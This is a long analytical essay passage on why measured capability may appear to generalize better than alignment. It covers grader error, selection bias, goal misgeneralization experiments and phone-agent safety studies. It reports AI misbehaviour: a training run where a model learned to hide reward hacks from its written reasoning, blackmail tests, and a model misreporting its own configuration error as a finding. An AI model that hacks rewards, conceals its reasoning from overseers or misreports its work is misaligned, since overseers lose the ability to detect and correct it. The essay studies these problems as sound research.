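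There is good evidence that reports of AI capabilities select for successes. The mathematician Terence Tao described AI's results in mathematics as "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures", according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* reports that in early 2026, when individual solutions to Erdős problems were attracting wide attention, the success rate in a database of AI attempts was only 1% to 2%. Models have improved a great deal since then, but announcements can still leave out the failures. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (August 2026) presents "a selection of ten results", all on problems that had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade. Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI had not revealed how many other problems it had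 tried without success. Adamczewski and Bloom call such announcements a numerator without a denominator, because they report successes but not the number of attempts. To measure both, they fixed their 68 conjectures in advance and gave every model one attempt at each, with a budget of $300 per attempt. GPT-6 Astra settled two, and the other four models settled none.

OpenAI supplied a denominator in October. It had given an internal model about 4,000 problems and published results on 372 of them, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). That is a rate of about 9%. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as full solutions, which would be about 6% of all the problems. Either rate is very high for open problems in mathematics, and being selected did not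 make the ten solutions in August any less correct. But without a denominator, those ten could have come from a model that solves most such problems or from one that solves very few.

Selection can also inflate an average. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by users' votes, let a few companies, chiefly Meta, Google and Amazon, test several versions of a model privately and submit only the score of the version they preferred. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. In experiments on the real site, a company could gain an advantage even by entering identical copies of a model, because some scored higher by luck. If the errors in ten such scores follow a bell curve, the highest score will on average be about one and a half standard deviations too high. A company that publishes that score as its model's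 average is reporting a best case.

The evidence is weaker for alignment. Summerfield and colleagues argue that researchers may select findings from adversarial testing to make them more striking, both in work on scheming and in other areas of AI safety. They acknowledge that most of the papers they discuss give rates, but complain that the discussion often dwells on a few vivid examples and that later writers drop the original cautions. They recommend publishing each example with its frequency and the circumstances that produced it. They criticize how researchers present results but do not measure how many uneventful tests went unpublished, whereas the database of Erdős attempts provided such a measure for failed proofs.

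Selective publication may also make alignment look better than it is. Developers have commercial reasons to withhold embarrassing failures, and sometimes scientific reasons too. Anthropic, for example, withheld the full results of its blackmail tests on Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model had recognized the scenarios. Academic researchers may prefer to publish striking failures while companies prefer to publish good results, and nobody can work out the net effect from published results alone.

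## Unequal ease of checking the two

The calculations so far assume that the expert who marks the insurance model's replies never makes a mistake. Real graders make mistakes, and some things are much easier to mark than others. A program can compare the model's payout with the correct figure in a fraction of a second. To decide whether the model misled the customer, somebody has to read the conversation, look up the policy and work out what the customer would have understood, and two careful readers may still disagree.

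People who compare how capabilities and alignment generalize are often comparing something easy to check with something hard to check. The most celebrated capability results come from mathematics and programming, where a proof checker or a set of tests can show whether an answer is correct, while many of the most worrying questions about alignment concern honesty and intent. There are exceptions on both sides. Whether an agent opened a file that its instructions put off limits can be checked from a log of file access, and nobody can tell at a glance whether a research plan is good.

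### The asymmetry of verification

Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), points out that many tasks are much easier to check than to do. A sudoku may take an hour to solve and a minute to check. Other tasks, such as adding two 900-digit numbers, are about as hard to check as to do. Sometimes checking is harder. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but it would take years to find out whether it was good for people.

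Preparation can make checking easier, as in Wei's examples of an answer key for a mathematics competition and a thorough set of test cases for a program. The insurance company could pay an expert to work out the correct payout for a thousand claims, then use the answers to check any number of models with little extra work. It would have more trouble preparing a key for honesty, because a list of known lies identifies only those lies, while a correct payout rules out every wrong answer, including ones nobody anticipated.

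Wei's "verifier's law" is that the easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train AI to do it. Wei lists five properties that make a task checkable in this sense. Here is how two parts of the insurance model's job compare.

| Wei's property | Calculating the payout | Treating the customer honestly |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone agrees what a good answer is | Yes, if the policy is clear | Often not, for example on how much the model should volunteer |
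| A check takes seconds | Yes, with an answer key | A careful human check takes minutes |
| Many checks can run at once | Yes | Only if a program or model does the grading |
| The check closely tracks quality | Yes | A confident falsehood may get good marks |
| Answers can be ranked | Yes, by the size of the error | Roughly |

Wei supports the law by observing that most AI benchmarks have been easy to check and that AI has solved most of them. But Wei also says that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. Popular benchmarks would then consist of checkable tasks even if models were equally good at tasks that are hard to check. AI's success on these benchmarks shows that models do well where checking is easy, but not that they do worse elsewhere.

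Wei's main example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes many solutions to a problem, scores them, and builds on the best. It can work on problems such as finding the smallest hexagon that holds eleven hexagons of a given size. Wei notes that such a system does not need to generalize in the usual sense, because it practices on the same problem it has to solve. An impressive result of this kind is therefore weak evidence that a capability will hold up on a new type of task.

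### What a good checker adds

A good checker helps in training because the developer can use it to decide which answers to reward. In November 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy made much the same point as Wei, describing checkability as the extent to which an AI can "practice" a task.

Suppose the insurance model has two ways of working through a claim, one of which gives the right payout 60% of the time and the other 50%. With a perfect grader, about 380 trials of each would give the developer an 80% chance of detecting the difference by a standard statistical test. If the grader instead gets one verdict in five wrong at random, it will approve 56% of the answers from the better method and still 50% from the other, and the developer will need about 1,080 trials of each for the same chance of detecting the difference. In general, if a grader rejects a share a of good answers and accepts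 a share m of bad ones, the measured difference between two methods is the true difference multiplied by 1 − a − m.

Random mistakes like these slow learning but don't bias it. Consistent mistakes are worse. If the grader prefers confident replies whether or not they are true, more training will make the model more confident and perhaps less honest.

A good checker also helps after training, by picking out the best of several attempts. In an earlier example, the insurance model got a certain kind of claim right only 5% of the time, but a perfect checker could almost always find a correct answer among a hundred drafts. A less reliable checker might accept every correct answer but also 5% of the wrong ones. On average, it would accept about five correct drafts and five wrong ones, so if the company picked one of these at random, it would be right only about half the time. The near-perfect score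 in the earlier example therefore depended on the checker as well as the model.

The company could select honest replies in the same way if it had a reliable honesty checker. Without one, it has to send the customer a reply that may be dishonest. So when capability scores benefit from selection and alignment scores do not, the difference may reflect how the company can use the model in practice, but it does not show that the model's competence generalizes better than its honesty.

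### False alarms and missed violations

Grading mistakes have an especially large effect on worst-case scores. Suppose the insurance model never misleads anyone, but the grader wrongly flags 1% of acceptable replies. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that the grader flags at least one of 500 replies is

1 − 0.99^500 = 99.3%.

Reporting only the worst result will therefore almost certainly make a faultless model appear to have misled a customer. The next table shows the chance of at least one false alarm for graders of different quality.

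| Acceptable replies wrongly flagged | 50 replies | 500 replies | 5,000 replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 39.5% | 99.3% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.9% | 39.4% | 99.3% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.5% | 4.9% | 39.3% |

A faultless model has at least a 95% chance of a clean record over 500 replies only if the grader wrongly flags no more than about one acceptable reply in 10,000, and few people judge honesty that reliably.

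The same arithmetic can inflate capability results. Suppose a model cannot do a task, but the grader wrongly accepts 1% of its answers. Over 500 attempts, there is a 99.3% chance that the grader accepts at least one, and a best-case report would then count the model as capable. The same error rate in alignment grading can make a model that never misbehaves look misaligned. Proof checkers nearly eliminate the problem in mathematics, but other capability tests remain vulnerable to it, as the illegitimate successes in METR's results show.

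Graders also miss violations, which makes a model look better. Suppose the insurance model misleads one customer in 1,000, and the grader catches 80% of these cases while wrongly flagging 1% of acceptable replies. In 100,000 conversations, the grader will miss about 20 violations and flag about 80, but it will also flag about 999 acceptable replies, so fewer than one flag in thirteen will be correct.

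If the model misleads customers twice as often after a change of task, the number of flags will rise only from about 1,079 to 1,158. The developer would need about 23,000 conversations in each setting to have an 80% chance of detecting this doubling with a perfect grader, and about 280,000 with this grader.

A developer that knows the grader's error rates can correct for them. If a is the share of acceptable replies the grader wrongly flags and m is the share of violations it misses, then

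violation rate = (flag rate − a) / (1 − a − m).

In the example, (1.079% − 1%) / 0.79 gives the correct rate of 0.1%. But the correction is very sensitive to a, the share of acceptable replies that the grader wrongly flags. If the developer estimated a at 0.9% instead of 1%, the corrected rate would more than double, to about 0.23%. At 1.1%, it would be negative.

Having people review only the flagged conversations is more practical. Reading 1,079 conversations is far less work than reading 100,000, and it should remove most of the false alarms. But the reviewers would never see the 20 violations the grader missed. They would have to read nearly 15,000 unflagged conversations for a 95% chance of finding even one. The developer could instead plant conversations that contain known violations and count how many the grader misses, but this would measure only how well the grader catches the kinds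 of violation somebody thought to plant.

Error rates can also change with the task, which is a particular problem for measuring generalization. Suppose a grader wrongly flags 1% of acceptable replies in furniture conversations but 2% in insurance conversations, because insurance language triggers more false alarms. A faultless model's chance of getting ten acceptable verdicts in a row would fall from 90.4% to 81.7%. The developer might report that the model's alignment had failed to generalize, although only the grader's accuracy had fallen.

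Model graders make large tests affordable, but they have their own biases. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tested whether models could do its staff's work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that the models preferred their own output to better work by people. A model grading an alignment test with the same preference might be too lenient toward replies that resemble its own. If so, repeating the test would not correct the error.

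### A penalty on written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. This can make their intentions easier to check, because a plan to take a shortcut often appears in the reasoning. One such shortcut is reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward by satisfying the grader without properly doing the task, for example by writing a program that passes the tests but does not work.

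In October 2026, Google described a small training run in which a penalty for such shortcuts had accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was not part of any production model, so the results do not describe Gemini 4 Argon itself. During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features associated with hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

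To interpret these figures together, suppose that some number of attempts at the start of training produced 100 hacks, and that hacks rose in line with the suspicious features.

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Hacks not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| All hacks | 100 | 126 |

A grader who read only the reasoning would have seen about a tenth fewer hacks, although there were about a quarter more. One who counted suspicious words would have been even more encouraged. (These totals are rough, because a suspicious feature is only an indirect sign of a hack.)

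The visible measure was misleading because a model can avoid a penalty on its reasoning either by no longer taking shortcuts or by no longer writing about them. Training rewards both, and the model still benefits from a shortcut that satisfies the rest of the grading. At the start, the reasoning was quite a good guide to the model's behavior, and anyone relying on it would have missed only 11.2% of the shortcuts. Training with the penalty raised that miss rate to 36.4%.

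Google also had a similar run for comparison, in which the grading no longer took the reasoning into account. In that run, the model mentioned hacks about as often at the end as at the beginning. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to mention hacks less, but it does not show that the penalty caused the additional hacks, which might have appeared in training anyway. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the episode as an example of why Google does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

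Google could discover the problem because the hacks left traces in the solutions, so it could check for them without relying on the model's account of itself. A misleading reply to an insurance customer may leave no comparable trace. If a developer trained the insurance model not to write about deceiving customers, and then judged its honesty by what it wrote, the model could appear to become more honest while deceiving just as many people.

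### Capability where checking is hard

If alignment looks weaker than capability partly because it is harder to check, capability should also look weaker where it is hard to check. Some evidence suggests that it does.

In October 2026, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Staff judged the results by the standards they apply to one another. The two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Models generally did better on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis than on work that required judgment. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the tested models' output limit too low, so 22% of runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as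 an important finding about the models.

Epoch published another round of tests in November, and none of the six models met its employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 82%, although the two were roughly tied on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Models with similar benchmark results can evidently differ a good deal on work that people have to grade by hand.

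METR found a similar pattern that month when it added more open-ended tasks to its measurements. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) relays a report that some abilities were still improving exponentially while models remained weaker at judgment than at coding. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful.

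These findings fit Wei's prediction that AI will be much stronger at tasks that are easy to check. But two features of Epoch's test may make the contrast look sharper than it is. One is that a model has to meet every requirement before Epoch considers a task safe to automate. When a task has many requirements, a model that is very likely to meet each one can still fail the task more often than not. This standard resembles the all-attempts standard that people usually apply to alignment, and it made capability look much less impressive.

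The choice of tasks also affects the results. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task from the October set because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try. Removing a task that no longer distinguished between models was reasonable, but dropping the tasks AI has mastered will tend to make it look as if AI has mastered none. The results also cover only one point in time, and performance is changing quickly. Fable 5.2 averaged about 82% in November, compared with 65% for Fable 5.1 in October, though part of the rise could come from differences between the two rounds.

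An objective score doesn't guarantee success either. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which models were asked to discover a new training technique as good as one from a recent paper they had not seen. A computer could measure how much each technique improved performance. The models ran experiments costing thousands of dollars in computing time, but their best efforts achieved only 15% of the recent paper's gains. Wei's law applies only to solvable tasks, and a clear score may not be enough when each attempt is expensive or good ideas are rare.

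Checkability seems to matter, but so do difficulty, cost and the strictness of the standard. Comparing a model's proofs with its honesty varies several of these at once. A more informative test would compare honesty with an ability that is also hard to check, such as research judgment, or mathematical ability with good conduct that a program can verify, such as staying within access permissions.

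### Wentworth's argument from feedback

Some researchers think the difficulty of checking alignment is a reason to expect a real gap. In 2022, the AI safety researcher Ramana Kumar published a list of arguments that capabilities generalize further than alignment. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, replied in a comment that the list did not quite capture the main argument.

Wentworth's argument begins with the feedback that a developer uses to train a model. The insurance company might train its model on customers' ratings, which are a poor substitute for honesty because customers may give high ratings to pleasant falsehoods. The usual answer is that the company will notice the problem and improve the feedback, perhaps by investigating complaints. But complaints are imperfect feedback too, because a customer who believes a false refusal has no reason to complain. An audit would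 catch only what the auditors recognized as dishonest. However many checks the company adds, the process depends on people noticing that something is wrong, and Wentworth holds that they often can't, even in hindsight.

On this view, capability does not have the same problem, because almost any feedback on a reasonably difficult task will favor a more capable model. Even feedback that rewards deceiving the auditors will favor one, since deceiving them takes skill. Wentworth concluded that alignment will take more than feedback, not that it is impossible.

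One reply is that feedback can change the model in the right way without perfectly describing what the developer wants. If the company penalizes every lie it catches, the model may become honest even where nobody could catch it lying. But it may instead learn to lie only when it will get away with it, and the same feedback is consistent with both outcomes. Google's training run is a small example of the second outcome, because the model learned from the penalty to keep quiet about its shortcuts and went on taking them.

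Another reply is that people's judgments are unreliable mainly in borderline cases. Almost anyone could say that they do not want an AI system to kill them, provided they understood that its plan would do so. Other AI systems could help them understand, for instance by criticizing the plan in a debate before a human judge. But training will favor whatever the judge approves. Debate would be a sufficient safeguard only if exposing a deception were easier than carrying it out in nearly every case, because a model under strong pressure to win approval will tend to find the exceptions.

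Wentworth's argument seems strongest for subtle deception and weaker for conduct that leaves a record. Anthropic did find the break-ins during its cybersecurity tests, though late, and could train later models with them in mind. A developer can't tell from its list of discovered failures how many others it missed, but capability tests have the same problem, since graders sometimes accept memorized answers and illegitimate solutions. The difference is one of degree. Somebody who checks the accounts will probably notice a wrong payout, but a customer who gives up a valid claim may never learn that it was valid.

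### Millidge's argument from judgment

Millidge draws the opposite conclusion from a similar observation. He argues that a model's grasp of what people value should generalize further than its ability to act, because judging an outcome is usually easier than bringing it about. People can know that they don't want a nuclear reactor to explode without knowing how to build one. Similarly, a model could recognize a harmful outcome in a field where it is not yet competent.

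Many of Wei's examples support the premise. A team of engineers may need years to build a large website, but an ordinary user can quickly tell whether it works. However, the user can check only part of what matters, and wouldn't notice if a website that worked perfectly was also selling their personal data. Wei's example of the new diet is also awkward for Millidge, because many of the outcomes we care about most take years to appear.

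Judging is even harder when someone is trying to deceive the judge. The deceiver needs to find only one false claim that sounds convincing, while the judge has to be ready for all of them. It is also much harder to show that a model is always honest than to show that one reply was honest, because the first claim covers every reply.

Some evidence also suggests that today's models are not especially good judges. In METR's November tests, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and Epoch found that models prefer their own work, as described above. These results don't show that models misunderstand human values, but they do show that a model's judgment can fall short on open-ended questions, even though judging is supposed to be the easier part.

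In Millidge's defense, the claim is only comparative. A model's judgment could get worse in unfamiliar fields but still decline less than its ability to act, and a model that cannot act effectively in a field can do less damage there. A model that judges reasonably well could also help people notice failures, which would weaken Wentworth's argument. But people would then depend on the model to tell them what matters and present it fairly. If they could not check its account, they would need to know already that it was honest.

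### Easy to learn and easy to measure

Wentworth doubts that people can tell when a model has behaved badly, while Millidge expects the model itself to be able to tell good outcomes from bad ones. Both could be right, since the insurance model might be able to identify a reply as misleading when neither the customer nor the auditor could, and might still send it.

The disagreement is clearer if we separate how easily a model can learn something from how easily people can measure whether it has. Adding two numbers is easy to learn and easy to measure. Discovering a better training technique has so far been hard for models to learn, but Owen and Bye could measure it with a single score. Honesty might be easy to learn, because a model trained on huge amounts of human writing has probably picked up the concept, but would still be hard to measure. A model's honesty could then carry over to new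 tasks better than its arithmetic does, and a test with an unreliable grader could easily miss this or suggest the opposite.

Wentworth argues that if people cannot measure honesty, they cannot reward it reliably, and so a model may not learn it. But developers can still train honesty in the cases where they can measure it. The insurance company could train its model on claims where it knows all the facts and can catch every lie, and hope that the model stays honest on claims where it does not. Researchers can test this by asking the model questions to which they know the truth but the grader used in training does not, without revealing that they know. If the model stayed honest, the link between being hard to measure and being hard to learn would be weaker than Wentworth's argument requires. If it began to lie, its honesty would have failed to generalize from answers the grader could check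 to answers it could not, which is the kind of failure ordinary tests are least able to detect.

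## Deciding whether a failure counts against ability or alignment

A grader who knows that an outcome was bad still has to decide what went wrong before scoring either capability or alignment. When the insurance model wrongly refuses a claim for a burst pipe, the refusal counts against its capability if it misread the policy and against its alignment if it misled the customer.

Suppose experts review 100 insurance conversations and find 20 wrongful refusals. In four of them, the model's working notes show that it misread the policy. In another four, the notes show that it understood the policy and discouraged the customer anyway. In the other twelve, the experts can't tell from the notes why the model refused.

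| How the experts treat the twelve unclear cases | Capability score | Alignment score |
|---|---|---|
| As mistakes | 84% | 96% |
| As misconduct | 96% | 84% |
| Half as mistakes, half as misconduct | 90% | 90% |
| As both | 84% | 84% |

The experts can report a 12-point gap in either direction, or no gap, without disagreeing about anything that happened.

### The CoinRun experiment

The best-known experiment on this problem uses CoinRun, a simple video game introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). A character starts at the far left of a level and has to reach a coin at the far right. Hitting an obstacle ends the level, and the only reward is for collecting the coin.

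Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels where a coin always lay next to the wall at the right-hand end. When they tested the agent on levels where the coin could be anywhere within reach, it still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. Getting the coin and getting to the end had earned the same reward during training, so nothing had taught the agent to tell them apart. This is the standard example of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal.

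In a test of what the agent was heading for, the end wall was made passable. The agent kept going right all 114 times it reached the wall, so it had not simply learned to run there. But the part of the system that estimates future reward gave its highest estimates just before the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference to them. The part that chooses actions and the part that estimates reward had learned different substitutes for the coin, so "the agent's goal" is less well defined than the phrase suggests.

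The problem was also fairly easy to reduce. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels made the agent much better at going for it.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the basic *CoinRun* experiment and found that the agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of 50,000 levels. A program that only moved and jumped to the right at random got it in 55.50%, because the coin is often in the way, so the agent's score is weak evidence that its goal survived. With so many levels, the 3.63-point difference is too large to be luck, but the trained agent may simply have been better at staying alive. The agent would also jump against the right-hand wall indefinitely with the coin in plain view behind it.

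How much of the goal carried over depends on the comparison. The agent's raw score is 59%. If we count only success beyond the random program's, the agent achieved 3.63 of a possible 44.5 percentage points, or 8%. But some coins are hard to reach even for an agent that is trying to get them. Armstrong and colleagues trained another agent on the new levels after a person had indicated which of two candidate goals was right, and it got 71.70% of the coins. If that is the realistic maximum, the original agent achieved 3.63 of 16.2 points, or 22%.

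### Credit for competence at the wrong goal

Langosco and colleagues counted a capability failure when the agent died or got stuck, and a goal failure when it missed the coin and reached the end. They measured capability failures on the training levels and goal failures on the levels with moved coins, so their graph does not compare the two under the same shift. This probably matters little here, since moving a coin doesn't make the obstacles any harder. But a goal failure also requires the agent to finish the level. If a skilled agent and a clumsy one both ignore coins, and the clumsy one dies in half of its levels, it will have roughly half as many goal failures even though its goal is no better.

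A more basic unevenness is that the agent gets credit for competence at whatever goal it turned out to pursue, but it counts as aligned only if that goal matches one the designers chose beforehand. If observers can pick the goal after watching the agent, they can judge almost any behavior competent at something. For example, they could judge an agent that never moves to be competent at standing still.

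Langosco and colleagues try to rule out such cases in their formal definition. The agent must earn little reward in the new situation, and its path must fit the pursuit of some goal better than it fits a fixed rule for reacting to what the agent sees. In a small grid, they calculated a 99.99% probability of goal-directed behavior for a path that led reliably to the wrong place, and only about 7% for one that imitated an agent with a single memorized route. They acknowledge that the calculation soon becomes impractical in larger environments. For CoinRun, the evidence comes from watching the agent and from experiments like the one with the wall, and it is decent because the agent could have stopped there.

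*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) adds the condition that the model must be capable of the intended goal in the new situation. Otherwise, the failure is one of capability. The paper provisionally counts a model as capable of a task if a better prompt or a little extra training would get it to do the task well quickly, compared with learning it from scratch. CoinRun is less clear-cut by this standard. Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent might not recognize a coin in an unfamiliar place, which most people would call an inability. One could check by giving the trained agent a little practice with moved coins and seeing how quickly it learned to collect them.

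The added condition also sets an uneven standard, because it counts what the model could do after some tuning as its ability, but only what it pursues without tuning as its goal. This seems right for deciding whether a particular failure is misalignment, since we blame a person for saying something false only if they knew the truth. But it is an unfair way to compare how well ability and goals generalize, because a little tuning might repair the goal too.

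The uneven scoring is therefore part of the concept of goal misgeneralization. It becomes a bias when people use examples of goal misgeneralization as evidence of how often capabilities generalize when goals don't, because an example only qualifies if the agent kept its ability and pursued the wrong goal. To estimate that frequency, we would also have to count the agents that pursued the right goal but lacked the ability to reach it, such as those that headed for the coin and fell into the lava.

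Shah and colleagues describe one agent that failed in both ways. It had learned to visit colored spheres in the right order by following an expert. When they turned its view upside down, it got stuck. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, it skillfully followed the bot and collected penalty after penalty. Whether ability or the goal failed first depended on which change the researchers made. (The penalties also show why goal misgeneralization worries people more than incompetence. An agent that did nothing would have scored about zero.)

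Shah and colleagues' language-model example is more debatable. They gave Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, ten sample conversations in which it had to ask for the values of two unknowns before evaluating an expression. When they asked it for 6 + 2, it asked what 6 was. They attribute this to a misgeneralized goal of asking at least one question before answering. Someone else could reasonably call it a silly mistake and count it against the model's capability instead.

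### Measuring success at the unintended goal

A fairer check is to score the same behavior against both goals. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) did this in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, using a simulated mouse in a maze. The cheese was usually in the top-left corner during training and usually somewhere else in the test levels. In those test levels, they measured how much reward the mouse earned for reaching the cheese and how much it would have earned if the reward had been for reaching the corner.

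| Reward for the cheese | Reward for the corner | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| High | High or low | The goal carried over |
| Low | High | The ability carried over, but the goal did not |
| Low | Low | The ability failed, or the mouse pursued something else |

This is an improvement, because both scores come from the same levels under the same shift, and the researchers named the unintended goal in advance. But they could name it only because they had designed the maze. If the insurance model stopped serving its customers well, nobody would know whether to check how well it earned high ratings, kept conversations short or minimized payouts. A model that did badly on all three might be incompetent, or it might be pursuing a fourth goal nobody had thought of.

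With ordinary training, the mouse pursued the wrong goal until about 10% of the training levels separated the two goals. The same was true of a second game, which involved collecting keys and opening chests. In a third, with the cheese on a dish, about 1% was enough.

Training can leave the wrong goal in place because it judges the mouse by its average score. Suppose every level is worth at most one point and training stops once the mouse's average is within 0.01 of the best possible. If only 1% of the levels separate the goals, a mouse that always heads for the corner loses at most 0.01 on average, so training may never correct it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore tried methods that look for levels where the mouse falls furthest short of the best possible score. Their strongest version, which was given the best score for each level, worked well in all three games even when only one level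 in 100,000 separated the goals. A version that had to estimate the best score did badly in the game with keys. An average over test levels could hide the wrong goal in the same way, so a tester who wants to know which goal the mouse has learned should concentrate on levels where the goals conflict.

Another safeguard against inventing a goal after the fact is to check whether the goal predicts behavior. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find objects in mazes, such as a red cross or a black ring. Twelve agents trained on one object each, and 96 trained on two in succession. Each agent then faced 276 new environments, each with a different pair of objects, for 100 rounds per environment. They used each agent's results on three-quarters of the pairs to score every object, then predicted which object that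 agent would reach more often in each remaining pair. The predictions were right 89.73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The agents' choices followed patterns even in situations their training had never covered. Shape tended to matter more than color. Agents also kept some of their preference for the first object after training on the second, and reversing the order of training could change the final preferences considerably. Brown and Young separately recorded how often an agent reached neither object within 200 steps, which helps to avoid mistaking a lack of skill for a preference.

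A consistent preference isn't necessarily misaligned, though. If an agent has trained on red crosses and must choose between a red ring and a black cross, its training didn't determine which is right. Langosco and colleagues ran a similar test on an agent trained to reach a yellow line. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time. They count this as goal misgeneralization only if the designers wanted lines rather than gems. Reaching either object shows that the agent can find its way through a maze, but its alignment score depends on what the designers intended, which the training didn't convey.

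### When inability passes for safety

The opposite error is to give a model credit for good conduct when it was merely unable to do harm. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safe, or Simply Incapable?*, looked for this error in agents that operate a smartphone. In one example, a user asks the agent to download a song, and a page appears that requires a paid subscription. A safe agent asks the user before paying, and an unsafe one taps the button to subscribe. An incompetent agent may tap an empty part of the screen, which also spends no money but shows no sign of good judgment.

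Tang and colleagues collected 700 such moments from more than 130 apps and asked eight models for their next action. They sorted each action as safe, unsafe or not useful, and also calculated

conditional safety = safe actions / (safe actions + unsafe actions).

This measure leaves out the cases where the model did nothing relevant. The results below are percentages for four of the models, on the 684 cases that a program could score.

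| Model | Success on general phone tasks | Safe | Unsafe | No useful action | Conditional safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.9 | 62.0 | 10.4 | 27.6 | 85.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.0 | 57.9 | 7.9 | 34.2 | 88.0 |
| MobileAgent 3.5 | 52.8 | 15.9 | 34.8 | 49.3 | 31.4 |
| AutoGLM 9B | 26.7 | 19.0 | 9.5 | 71.5 | 66.7 |

A test that recorded only harm would rank AutoGLM, which avoided unsafe actions 90.5% of the time, slightly above Gemini at 89.6%. Yet AutoGLM chose the safe action in fewer than one case in five. It would probably take more unsafe actions if its developers made it better at using a phone.

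Claude Opus 4.6 and MobileAgent 3.5 are almost level on general tasks, but when they produced a relevant action, Claude chose safely in 88.0% of cases and MobileAgent in 31.4%. Claude's coordinates were systematically off, so Tang and colleagues accepted less accurate clicks from it in the general test, and the near tie depends partly on this allowance. Across the eight models, general performance had a correlation of 0.91 with producing any relevant action and only 0.24 with choosing safely when they did. With so few models, the second figure is very uncertain and is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8.

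When Tang and colleagues withheld the screenshots in 200 cases, the average rate of unsafe actions fell from 13.0% to 4.1%, but the rate of useless actions rose from 35.3% to 77.0%. Conditional safety, calculated from these averages, hardly changed, going from about 80% to 82%. Judged by the rate of unsafe actions alone, the models would have seemed safer when they couldn't see the screen.

The measure also scores each model only on cases where it did something relevant, so different models are scored on different cases. AutoGLM's 66.7% comes from 28.5% of the cases, and these may have been unusually easy. The scores also depend on the mix of cases. On 102 harder cases, where the safe and unsafe actions were both clicks on different parts of the screen, MobileAgent's conditional safety was 80.0% and Claude's was 88.9%. Much of the difference between them in the full test seems to come from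 harmful instructions, which MobileAgent usually followed and which accounted for more than half of its unsafe actions. Where the right response is to stop, the scoring also counts any readable attempt to continue as unsafe, even a clumsy one that would have achieved nothing.

A useless action is not always a sign of inability. In 98 cases, a model asked the user what to do when the answer key expected a particular click, and the scoring counted this cautious response as a capability failure. Counting all 98 as safe would raise a model's safe rate by at most 4.8 points. Changing the instructions about when to ask permission also raised the same Claude model's rate of useless actions from 38.0% to 51.5%.

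Conditional safety keeps incompetence out of the safety score, much as Harding and Sharadin keep unwillingness out of the capability score by measuring ability only on outputs where the model was trying. Both methods discard data, and changing the task can change which data they discard. A developer who reports conditional safety before and after a shift should therefore also report how many cases remain each time.

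### When inability passes for harm

Incompetence can also make a model look dangerous. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, fine-tuned four small language models on tasks such as school mathematics and science quizzes, then asked them 1,840 unsafe questions. Some models trained on multiple-choice or yes/no questions kept giving one-letter or one-word answers, even when asked for help with something harmful. Llama Guard, Meta's model for recognizing harmful content, judged many of these replies unsafe, although a single letter gives no usable help.

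Fine-tuning had damaged the model's ability to hold a conversation, but a researcher who looked only at the harmfulness scores might conclude that it had damaged the model's values. Vishnubhotla and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the training settings by how well the model learns its task, and checking whether its answers are coherent, before drawing conclusions about safety. Measuring task learning also helps researchers decide when to test, because harmfulness generally rose during the first one or two passes through the training data and then fell, while accuracy on the task kept improving. After five passes, both of the larger models were about as safe as before fine-tuning. A study that stopped after one pass would have reported a loss of safety in models that few developers would have released because they had not finished learning the task.

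They consider "safe" a better label than "unsafe" for the meaningless answers. The three-way sorting in the phone study suggests that it would be better to count such answers as neither.

### Consistent and erratic errors

A different approach is to ask whether a model makes the same error every time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, divide a model's errors into a consistent part and an erratic part, using the statistical formula

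error = bias² + variance.

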